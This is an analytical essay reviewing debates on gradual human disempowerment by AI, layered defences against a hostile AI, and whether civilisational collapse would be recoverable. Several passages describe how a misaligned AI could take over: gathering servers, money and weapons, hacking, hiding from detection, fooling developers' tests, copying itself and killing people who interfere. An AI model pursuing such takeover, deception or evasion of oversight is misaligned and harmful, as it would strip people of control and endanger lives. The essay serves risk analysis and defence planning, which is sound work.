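*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, is the most detailed published criticism of gradual disempowerment. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that the money would therefore go to AI systems. People own the data centres, factories and shares, so if AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may drive their pay down to the cost of running them, because it is easy to make more computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give people the proceeds.

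*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, proposes a kind of company for AI agents and accepts that such companies might come to control much of the economy. It argues that people would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also argues that taxes might distort the behaviour of AI systems less than that of human workers, since AI may have nothing clearly like leisure to prefer over work.

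However, ownership and votes both need a state to enforce them, and the loop described above weakens the state's reasons to do so. Ownership can also lose its value without anyone breaking the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

A small difference in growth would have a similar effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people own 90% of all capital and it grows by 10% a year after they have paid for food, housing and everything else. AI systems control the other 10%, which grows by 15% a year because they reinvest nearly everything. After 50 years the human share is just under half. Davidson's best answer is that AI systems needn't control any capital, since a person can let an AI system invest freely and still collect the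 profits.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, analyses the problem as a bargain over resources between people and an AI population with goals of its own. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people but makes resources *s* times as productive in their hands. People then need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI could keep without human labour and institutions. If the share people need is also enough to keep those institutions going, a deal can leave both sides better off only when:

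θ < 1 − 1/s

If *s* is 4, people need a quarter of the resources, and the AI will offer them that share only while it would lose more than a quarter of its productivity without them. Once the AI can maintain 80% of its productivity without people, it will offer them less than 20% of the resources. Everyone might accept such a deal peacefully, but people would still be worse off than if AI had never existed. If the AI doesn't need people at all, they can get the share they need only if they can threaten more than a quarter of its output.

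The model assumes that AI acts as a party with its own interests, which Davidson disputes. But Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. The bargain would then be between the owners of AI and everybody else.

Davidson largely accepts this. He thinks power will probably become extremely concentrated in a small group, and he finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose out while an elite stays in charge. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that labour-replacing AI further entrenches existing powers and gives society less reason to care about people. Davidson's objection is therefore strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives people outside the elite little reason to expect that they would keep their influence.

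### Whether AI advisers would help people resist

Davidson's second objection is that people would see the danger coming. If AI systems are truthful and loyal, presidents and company directors could ask them where current policies lead. Only a few governments and companies dominate advanced AI, so relatively few people would need to agree on a remedy, and they would have strong reasons to do so. Davidson guesses, without a model, that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, was far more pessimistic. In 2024, also without a model, he put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction.

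Advice helps only if it serves the right person. A ministry's AI system might serve the ministry, including its wish for a bigger budget, and a company's system would serve the company. Citizens would need advisers of their own, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that represent individuals and can keep up with faster institutions. People can also understand a problem without being able to solve it. For example, governments can understand an arms race and still be afraid to be the first to leave it.

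People also might not want the warning. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment conceals itself, because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. Someone whose values have shifted just wants different things and, unlike someone who has lost a job, doesn't notice a loss. This is a real difficulty, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, and ordinary cultural change would look much the same. Davidson replies that people who let AI exploit them would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

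Davidson also tries to build the strongest version of the opposing case, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs compete for users, who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. A minority keeps choosing truthful systems, but others treat this minority's warnings as an attack on their status. Nobody plans the outcome. The scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time without seeking power. Davidson doubts this would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, and they would probably either solve it or turn out to be far more misaligned than anyone had thought.

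People already let doctors and pilots decide things for them, and a well-aligned AI system might serve them better than either, so handing over decisions isn't always a loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes direct control of AI systems from control of the things people care about, which people might keep without the first kind. Handing over decisions becomes dangerous when people can no longer take them back.

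### Whether AI will replace most human work

The argument weakens if people remain necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which would still be far short of nearly all work. The Industrial Revolution eventually rewarded workers, but the economist Anton Korinek expects AI that matches people across most work to break that pattern. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports both views as positions in an open debate.

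Mohseni collects reasons to expect people to lose less influence. One is that new tasks for people may keep appearing. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that even if AI is better at everything, a limited supply of computing power could leave well-paid jobs for most people, because companies would save their AI for its most valuable uses. Smith adds that this may not hold if companies can turn energy into more computing power, because they might then profit from taking the energy that keeps people alive.

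In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit doubts that economic models can show whether people will lose influence, because these models usually change a few numbers and assume that the basic structure of society stays the same. This is a fair criticism of a model that takes property rights for granted, but it also means that nobody has a reliable forecast, including those who predict disempowerment.

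It is also doubtful that people had as much influence to begin with as talk of "losing control" implies. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* observes that even a large majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off today, because legal protections and procedures stand in the way. But those protections also depend on people, and a majority that keeps its view for several elections can usually change the law.

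Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, through feedback loops that only make things worse. Historically, people have organised against technologies, regulated them and fought over them. Jedlička is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance and explain why they expect competition to wear it down. But they give no example of a determined public trying to resist and failing, and workers losing their livelihoods would be unlikely to stay quiet while they could still vote and strike.

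Jedlička expects the correction to be disruptive, and he thinks the worst disruption might come before AI can replace most people, from conflict over the expectation that it will. A backlash strong enough to stop gradual disempowerment could therefore also cause the kind of strained period in which Christiano expects automated systems to fail together.

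## Whether resilience helps against a hostile and highly capable AI

Voters and strikers can oppose a loss of power that happens slowly and in the open. An AI system that was more capable than its opponents and trying to defeat them would be much harder to oppose. People who expect such a system to take over tend to think a strong society would fall about as easily as a weak one. If they are right, most of the measures that follow from the Cambridge view would do little against this danger.

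The exception that Liu and colleagues make for overwhelming hazards might cover a hostile and highly capable AI. Their examples include the physics accident described earlier and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in. They don't include AI, but they describe the usual fear of superintelligence as a fear that it will outmanoeuvre anyone who tries to persuade, control or coerce it. That description makes superintelligence an obvious candidate for the exception.

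The comparison with a physics accident fits the end of an AI takeover better than its beginning. An accident on that scale would alter everything around it, and nothing people had built could slow it down, but an AI system starts as a program on computers that somebody owns and can switch off. To take control of the world, it has to carry out a series of actions, any of which might fail. Once it held the power supply, the factories and the armed forces, people would have little left to resist with, and the exception would apply. Until then, the value of preparation depends on how many of those actions people can block.

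### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, writing from the University of Oxford, divide protection against extinction into three layers in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe begins. Response keeps a catastrophe that has begun from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. A hazard causes extinction only if it gets through all three:

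p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* the chance that response then fails, and *e* the chance that the last layer fails too.

They use "resilience" narrowly, for things like shelters, stored food and isolated communities. In the broader sense used earlier, resilience also includes much of their response layer, such as a power company's ability to run its grid without its usual software.

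Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to ask how many times their money could halve each. A probability close to 100% is usually very hard to halve. For example, the damage from a large asteroid is global almost immediately after it strikes, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food, and very little on keeping the damage from spreading. Where every layer of defence has a reasonable chance of working, the cheapest improvements to each soon run out, so funders with a large budget do best to spread it over all three.

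One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. It gets past prevention because nobody foresaw it. It gets past response because a single advance in its algorithms gives it great power in very few steps. That leaves few chances to intervene, although blocking even one step would help a lot. At the last layer, resilience, the AI is what the paper calls an agency risk, in which an agent deliberately tries to reach everyone. An intelligent agent can work out where survivors would hide, including places a virus might miss, such as a submarine.

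Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out the whole species would not be easy, even for AI. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* answers that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to kill the remaining people. That answer is convincing if the loss of control is permanent. Survivors in a bunker would then have suffered an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if no attack followed, because they could no longer decide humanity's future. The case for resilience against a hostile AI therefore has to rest mainly on the response layer, while people still have control to defend.

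### How an adversary changes the arithmetic

The probabilities in this table are invented. The first two rows describe an ordinary hazard, such as a natural pandemic. In the other rows, an adversary defeats each of the later layers at least 60% of the time.

| Case | Prevention fails | Response fails | Last layer fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hazard | 20% | 30% | 10% | 0.6% |
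| Ordinary hazard, prevention twice as good | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Adversary | 20% | 90% | 90% | 16.2% |
| Adversary, better last layer | 20% | 90% | 80% | 14.4% |
| Adversary, prevention twice as good | 10% | 90% | 90% | 8.1% |
| Adversary, both later layers better | 20% | 60% | 60% | 7.2% |

Halving the failure rate of either later layer would also bring the risk from the ordinary hazard down to 0.3%. Cutting the last layer's failure rate by 10 percentage points removes only 1.8 points of risk from the adversary, while halving the failure rate of prevention removes 8.1. This difference explains the Bay Area preference for work on the AI system itself.

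The last row shows how far the later layers would have to improve to reverse that preference. If the same measures strengthened both layers, they would match the better prevention once they cut each layer's failure rate to about 64%. That is a large improvement, and nobody knows whether it would cost more or less than making prevention twice as reliable.

The formula also does not account for measures that affect several layers at once, a limitation that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, good security at a data centre aids prevention by keeping criminals from stealing a dangerous model, and aids response by making it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Failures can also be linked, since an AI system that had fooled its developers' tests might well fool an emergency team that relied on the same tests.

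### What a hostile AI would need

The 90% figure is an assumption about how easily the AI system achieves its aims, and defenders of resilience dispute it. A takeover needs servers, money, accomplices and weapons. People can make each of these harder to get, which raises the level of ability a takeover requires. For example, cloud companies could check more carefully who rents their computers, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen what customers ask for.

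Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for defences of this sort. The cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist quotes his list of the ways an AI system could take over: by hacking computers, creating a "super-plague" or turning people against one another. He proposes defences against each. Those against hacking include formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires) and sandboxing (running a program where it can't affect the rest of the computer).

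Obstacles also slow a hostile AI down, which gives people more time to notice it. This delay helps far more if the AI sometimes makes mistakes that expose it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI takes three months to gather what it needs and that defenders have a 10% chance of discovering it in any month. It finishes undetected 73% of the time. If hardened systems stretch the work to a year, that falls to 28%. But if the AI hides so well that the monthly chance of discovery is 1%, the same delay only lowers its chance of finishing undetected from 97% to 89%.

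Discovery helps only if people can still act on it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend keeping plans for a power cut somewhere other than on a computer. The same caution would apply to plans for dealing with an AI system that might be reading its opponents' email.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) adds a practical reason to work on defence. Restricting what AI systems can do never works perfectly, blocks useful applications along with harmful ones, and becomes harder as smaller groups learn to train advanced systems. The paper recommends measures that avoid dangerous uses, defend against them or remedy the damage afterwards, and it applies this scheme to loss of control as well as to election manipulation and cyberterrorism. Prevention has to succeed at every company that builds a dangerous system, whereas better security makes a bank harder for any AI system to rob, whoever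 built it. The paper also predicts that adaptation on a sufficient scale will take deliberate effort and considerable investment.

### The capability gap and the number of systems

Whether obstacles hold depends on what technology the defenders have. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin points out that even the scenario's pessimistic world has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He thinks it is inconsistent to imagine that much progress and still leave people almost defenceless. He admits that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world, but the scenario is set in a more technologically advanced one. He argues that if one side has AI with extraordinary powers, the other side should have it too.

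A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, raises a strong objection in the thread *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the AI 2027 scenario, the best AI systems are all allied with one another, and they would also be designing the defences. If a defence stood in the way of a takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Buterin's argument therefore holds only if there are many capable AI systems that don't cooperate against people. The commenter doubts that having more AI companies would ensure this, since they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

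The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a simple model of why the number of superintelligent systems might matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 50% chance of being aligned. With only one system, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. With many, about half are aligned, and if the two groups bargain, the aligned ones secure roughly half the world's resources and humanity survives. Most people would prefer a guaranteed half of the resources to an even chance of getting all or none of them.

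They also warn that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or that the misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity whatever the others did. Alignment might also make a system less capable, which would weaken the side people depend on. Another difficulty is the LessWrong objection that if every company trains its AI in nearly the same way, the systems may be all aligned or all misaligned, in which case a thousand of them would be little safer than one.

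Resilience is nearly useless only if the hostile system is already far ahead of its opponents when it first acts against them, or gets far ahead before they can respond. People must also have no comparable AI system that they can trust. Cappelen and colleagues make the related argument that peace between states rests partly on deterrence, which requires opponents of roughly comparable power, and that people may have no way to threaten a far more powerful system.

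Resilience matters a great deal only if there is a period in which defenders can still block or catch the most capable hostile systems, probably with the help of trustworthy and similarly capable AI. Even a temporary period would be useful. If hardened systems delayed the first workable takeover by five years, alignment researchers would have five more years to work. Such a period is more likely if AI improves slowly and across many companies than if one company makes a sudden advance. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that current agents can already break into well-run companies, although people eventually noticed and stopped them.

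### Four ways humanity could survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues turn the usual argument round and ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They find four main possibilities, which work like successive layers of protection:

- In a technical plateau, the science proves too difficult and AI never becomes extremely powerful. They doubt this will last, and add that millions of merely human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons could be dangerous enough.
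- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The obstacle is that each country or company gains by continuing while the others stop.
- In alignment, powerful AI systems have no reason to destroy humanity. They needn't be saintly, since indifference would do. But if an indifferent system simply left for outer space, companies would go back to work on one they could use.
- In oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system that means to destroy them. Every known method depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

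Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance puts the risk at about 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance puts it at 0.01%. The paper mistakenly says that the optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is the ratio between their estimates of the risk of destruction, whereas their estimates of the chance of survival, 99.99% and about 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

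Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimist's figures unreasonable and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still be more than 75% confident in alignment and oversight to stay below that level. These figures are judgements, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. The estimate covers a few thousand years and counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but leaves out a future in which AI systems rule over people who otherwise live freely. Anyone who counts every irreversible takeover as a catastrophe should expect a higher figure.

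The philosophers are pessimistic about oversight largely because the period they consider is so long. A hypothetical constant risk of 0.1% a year would add up to about 63% over a thousand years, but if people halved the yearly risk every decade, the total would stay at about 2%. The philosophers accept that AI could help make AI safer, but they expect new abilities to keep appearing before anyone has learned to control them, so dangerous periods would recur.

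The four stories don't include a resilient society. If it were a fifth layer with a 50% chance of stopping a hostile AI after everything else had failed, it would cut the 6.25% to about 3.1%. A 10% chance would cut the figure only to 5.6%. In later replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree that they may have missed some ways of surviving, which makes their figure an upper bound, but they doubt it is much too high.

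In their account, resilience could even do harm. They think a ban is most likely to follow a serious accident, much as the Three Mile Island accident held back nuclear power in the United States. In one imagined case, safety technology saves a city from an AI system in 2030, so nobody stops the research. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They want people who work on AI safety to be ready to use any accident that occurs to win support for a ban, though they don't suggest letting accidents happen.

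### Vredenburgh's objection

*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), by Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, is a reply to the original paper. She argues that the original paper's model assumes what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, and so treats humanity as safe once any one survival story comes true. A technical plateau would rule out superintelligence, but ordinary AI systems would still spread through banks, governments and armies, and could leave them all fragile at once.

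The omission can greatly change the result. The optimist above gives a technical plateau a 90% chance and counts all those futures as safe. If weaker AI systems had a 5% chance of leading to collapse in those futures, they would add 4.5 percentage points to a risk that the optimist had put at 0.01%. The 5% is invented, but a much smaller figure would still add more risk than the optimist's entire original estimate.

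Vredenburgh compares this kind of danger to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so for a long time no failure was serious enough to bring about stricter rules. By the time a shock did cause failures, the whole system was fragile. Waiting for an accident before acting is a poor strategy here, because the first one serious enough to prompt action may be the collapse itself. She recommends watching for growing fragility and testing for it, as central banks do when they calculate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock.

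Cappelen and colleagues answer that their model can include slow dangers. If fairly weak AI systems led to extinction over several centuries, they were by definition powerful enough to cause it, so the case does not count as a technical plateau. This definition keeps the arithmetic consistent but makes the probability of a plateau much harder to estimate. To put it at 90%, the optimist has to believe that ordinary AI will not bring down society by any route, and the paper's discussion of computing power and self-improvement has little bearing on that. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to develop AI before either had built a powerful system. They leave such cases out because they aimed only to classify the ways humanity could survive AI.

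Cappelen and colleagues come closer to agreeing with Vredenburgh on the precautionary principle, which roughly says that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that one more AI system usually brings clear benefits and adds very little risk, so a government that judges each system separately may approve them all. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the government should also consider that each year's development makes the next year's harder to stop, as people come to depend on the technology. They concede that in practice it would be hard to tell when the accumulated risk had become too high.

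## Whether gradual damage could become permanent

A society that collapses may recover. The western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, but people went on farming its land, and Italians today live far better than their ancestors did under the emperors. Many other civilisations have collapsed, and no collapse so far has ended humanity or left it unable to recover. If AI helped cause a collapse that ended the same way, it would be a terrible disaster but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity would keep its long-term potential. Kasirzadeh considers this objection to her accumulative hypothesis.

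She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation. She cites Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life everywhere. In her MISTER scenario, a collapse likewise spreads worldwide.

This shows that a modern collapse could reach everyone, but not that it would last. Covid-19 is an awkward example of lasting damage, since world economic output passed its 2019 level again in 2021, and the connections that spread the disruption also helped distribute vaccines.

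A worldwide collapse might still be harder to recover from than a regional one, because nobody outside it could help. The eastern half of the Roman Empire outlasted the western half by almost a thousand years, and its scholars went on copying Greek books. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no surviving region to preserve knowledge. The lack of outside help supports Kasirzadeh's position better than the speed at which failures spread does, but research on recovery gives reasons to doubt that it is enough.

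### Whether survivors would recover

Writers use "collapse" in different senses. Sabin Roman, in *Theories and Models*, gives the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition, a rapid and significant loss of a society's established social and political complexity. The fall of Rome fits that definition. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, uses the word for a far worse event, in which nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power and effective government, fail at the same time for more than six months. No past collapse came close to that, so history can't settle whether people would recover from such a collapse.

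The historical evidence on recovery is mixed. A Happier World, a video channel, summarises the case for recovery in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans, but Europe's population recovered within two centuries. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, although it could draw on the rest of Japan. The population of the city of Rome took about 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak.

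Rodriguez considered three hypothetical catastrophes and judged how likely each was to cause extinction within about a generation.

| People killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

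She expects leftover food and supplies to last some survivors between a year and a decade, which would give them time to learn to farm or fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. She thinks extinction would become more likely than survival only if the number of people left fell to between 8,000 and 80,000.

Her main reason is that survivors would live in scattered groups, and a drought that killed one group would leave most of the others unharmed. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is:

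0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 3,000

If the survivors lived in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group had the same 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45%, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that such large groups would fare so badly. This argument makes interconnection somewhat less worrying, because a collapse cuts many of the connections through which it spreads.

Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent. If a single cause, such as a persistent pathogen, had a 5% chance of killing every group, the risk would be at least 5% however many groups there were. She also takes 100 to 1,000 people as the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth, a figure based on genetic diversity. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that the real minimum may be much higher, because people also need enough others to cooperate with.

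Rodriguez separates the question of whether civilisation would collapse from the question of whether people would survive, while Kasirzadeh's reply treats them as one. Some of the researchers Rodriguez mentions think modern systems are so fragile that civilisation would probably collapse if half the population, or even less, died. She doubts this, but someone who agreed with them could still accept her reasons for expecting people to survive.

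### Whether survivors would rebuild

Humanity could survive and still never regain modern technology. In a second study, drafted in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez examined a pessimistic case in which survivors' descendants fall back to hunting and gathering. She expects people would discover farming again, because it began independently in several regions after the climate settled about 11,700 years ago. Whether they would industrialise again is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. It may not have been a fluke, though, since by the eighteenth century new techniques spread so widely that a second, independent revolution had little chance to begin. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising.

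The descendants would have fewer easily reached natural resources than the first industrial societies did, but they could learn from abandoned machines and surviving books. Rodriguez estimated that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in her best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in her pessimistic case.

Rodriguez then put the odds of eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%. She based this on an assumed 1 in 870,000 chance per year that natural hazards wipe out humanity, which she derived from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. That comes to about 0.01% over 100 years and between 3% and 4% over 30,000 years. The method assumes that people will eventually rebuild unless something kills them first, so the high odds partly reflect that assumption. When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and that she now thought permanent stagnation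 somewhat more likely. Her biggest reason was that extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

Haydn Belfield reached a similar conclusion in a chapter of Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*. Commenting on A Happier World's script, he summarised the chapter as saying that extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely but cannot be ruled out. He considers it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world.

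Luke Kemp (2025), a research associate at CSER, is much more pessimistic. According to the publisher's description of his book *Goliath's Curse*, a future collapse "will likely be global, swift and irreversible" because modern systems are so fast, complex and interconnected. A longer description in a library catalogue adds that inequality and concentrated power weakened past societies before an outside shock brought them down, and that their collapse usually benefited most people. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Kemp thinks hunter-gatherer societies could break apart and come back together as conditions changed.

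That history supports the accumulative hypothesis in one respect, because it describes slow internal decay followed by a shock. It also gives a reason why past collapses are a poor guide to future ones, since peasants who stopped paying taxes to a fallen empire still knew how to grow food, and most people in modern cities do not. But speed and interconnection again explain why a collapse would be global and swift better than they explain why it would be irreversible, which would require people to lose something they could not replace.

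### Three ways damage could last

Survivors might lose the resources or knowledge they need to rebuild. Coal powered the first industrial societies, and people have already burned much of what was easiest to reach. Renewable energy might be hard to produce without existing industry. According to A Happier World, people would probably re-industrialise anyway, but even 80 million survivors would find it very hard if coal had become difficult to reach.

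AI would more likely contribute through a loss of knowledge. Rodriguez expects survivors' skills and books to speed up recovery, but she thinks rebuilding becomes much harder once everyone who ran the old systems has died. If engineers lost their skills by relying on AI, as the farmers did in the earlier example, a blackout lasting years would take away both the equipment and much of the practical knowledge needed to repair it. Printed manuals and regular training without AI would reduce this danger cheaply, so the danger is a weak basis for claiming that recovery would be impossible.

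An oppressive regime could become permanent without a collapse. AI surveillance could find opponents before they organised, and automated police would never refuse an order. Humanity might then survive in large numbers with no realistic way to change its government. Gradual disempowerment could be permanent in a similar way, even without a dictator. Rodriguez deliberately left unrecoverable dystopias out of her estimates, so her optimism about survival has little bearing on this risk.

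This route is also hard to combine with MISTER's ending. A worldwide surveillance state needs electricity, working computers and obedient officials, and the blackouts in that scenario would take away all three. An oppressive regime is therefore more likely to arise from damage that stops short of collapse, or during recovery, when frightened people might accept any government that restored order. Belfield's question about the politics of a recovered world applies here.

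Finally, the first disaster might leave people too weak to survive a later one. Rodriguez also excluded second catastrophes from her study of extinction. For three of her recovery times, the next table shows the chance that something kills everyone before recovery is complete. The first annual risk is her figure for natural hazards, and the other two are invented.

| Recovery time | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
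|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3,700 years | 0.4% | 3.6% | 31% |
| 33,000 years | 3.7% | 28% | 96% |

A quick recovery leaves little time for a second disaster, even when the yearly risk is fairly high. If recovery is very slow, even a small yearly risk makes extinction nearly certain, although the risk would probably not stay constant for so long. Nobody knows which of these cases is more realistic. Small, isolated populations would be easier to wipe out, and stored weapons or pathogens might outlast the states that guarded them. But people without industry couldn't build new missiles or train new AI systems, so some dangers would shrink.

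### Harms that need not be catastrophes themselves

The third route shows why a harm can matter for existential risk even if people would recover from it. Latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change, works in the same way. One of Arnscheidt and colleagues' examples is a programme that cools the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might work well for decades, but if a war stopped it, the planet would warm very quickly. They think climate change also creates latent risk, because it could hamper recovery from another catastrophe.

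Ord's concept of a risk factor is broader because the harm doesn't have to lie dormant first. His best-known example is war between great powers. People would probably recover from most such wars, but one could lead states to build more dangerous weapons or prevent them from cooperating against a pandemic.

The two ideas overlap but raise different questions. If a country relies on AI to run its farms, the harm appears only when the systems stop, so the important question is what would happen then. If rivalry over AI makes states less willing to cooperate, it adds to several other risks right away, and the question is by how much. A researcher who judged AI only by present-day damage would miss the danger to the farms.

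Both ideas weaken the recoverability objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-driven distrust raises the total existential risk this century from 10% to 10.5%. The distrust then accounts for half a percentage point of existential risk, even if people could restore trust within a generation. Supporters of the accumulative hypothesis could make this modest claim without showing that a collapse would be permanent. But they would no longer be claiming that small harms add up to a separate kind of catastrophe, because a risk factor can work by making a takeover or a nuclear war more likely.

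### How much depends on the word "decisive"

Kasirzadeh takes the name of the decisive hypothesis partly from a passage in Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord writes that he means a "single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total, and he calls an existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". She reads this as support for the view that such catastrophes are abrupt.

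"Decisive" can also mean final. On that reading, Ord requires a point after which humanity can't recover, but the causes can be gradual. A man who has a fatal heart attack after smoking for forty years dies at a particular moment, from damage that built up slowly. Kasirzadeh's definition of the accumulative hypothesis includes such a moment, when a triggering event causes "unrecoverable collapse". She acknowledges in a footnote that Ord contrasts the sudden threat of nuclear war with the gradual one of climate change, but adds that nobody had made this point about existential risk from AI.

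Much of this disagreement is therefore about words. If AI weakened society for fifty years and a cyberattack then destroyed it for good, Ord could call the collapse the catastrophe and Kasirzadeh could emphasise the fifty years before it, but they would agree about what happened. Ord's criterion fits less well where people lose control so gradually that nobody could say when the loss became irreversible. Even then, there may be a last year in which people could have reversed the loss, whether or not anyone noticed.

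The definition of existential risk makes a larger difference. *Democratising Risk* criticises researchers for defining it by the loss of enormous future value rather than by human extinction, because that definition depends on ethical assumptions that most people don't share. If only extinction counted, a permanent dictatorship would not qualify. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's opposing argument that extinction would be a far greater moral tragedy than the deaths of even 99% of people alive, because it would also prevent all future generations. Someone who cares mainly about people living now will find those two outcomes almost equally terrible, but someone who accepts Parfit's argument will care a great deal about whether a collapse is recoverable.

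Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which small AI harms add up to a global catastrophe that may not be existential. The recoverability objection doesn't affect this version. But whether people could rebuild after a worldwide collapse is still a factual question. On present evidence, permanent collapse looks possible but much less likely than collapse itself.

### Why warning signals may be hard to find

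Permanent damage would be less of a worry if people could see a collapse coming. Ecologists watch lakes and forests for slower recovery from disturbances, which can precede a tipping point. As recovery slows, successive measurements of the ecosystem also become more strongly correlated.

Detecting that rise takes a lot of data. Suppose the correlation is 0.5. With 1,000 daily readings from a lake, the margin of error is about 0.05 either way, so a rise to 0.7 would be obvious. With 30 yearly figures for a country's economy, the margin is about 0.3, and the same rise could easily be due to chance.

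Societies also change while researchers are measuring them. After a banking crisis, a government may rewrite the rules, so figures from before and after describe different systems. People also react to warnings. A report that banks are close to failing could start a bank run, or prompt a rescue that makes the report look mistaken. And a large enough shock can tip even a fairly stable society into a different state, without its recovery from smaller shocks slowing beforehand.

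Kasirzadeh suggests testing models of these processes against historical data and in controlled experiments. Ecologists can deliberately push a small lake past a tipping point, but researchers can't run that experiment on a civilisation. There are few well-recorded historical collapses, and researchers would also need to study societies that showed the same signs but survived.

Even a reliable signal would show only that a tipping point was near, not whether people could recover after crossing it. The method is more promising for a single system such as a power grid, where instruments take readings many times a second and small faults are common.

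## Evidence from software and infrastructure

Software failures are frequent, and engineers keep records of them, so researchers can study how failures spread and how long repairs take. Power grids, hospitals and banks all depend on software. AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws with little human help, which could make everything that depends on software more fragile. But defenders can use the same systems to find the flaws first, so AI could also make software safer.

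### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest computer failures on record by sending a faulty update to the program that protects its customers' Windows computers. The program runs so deep inside Windows that when it crashed, the whole computer crashed too, and many machines crashed again every time they restarted. No attacker was involved, and AI did not cause the failure.

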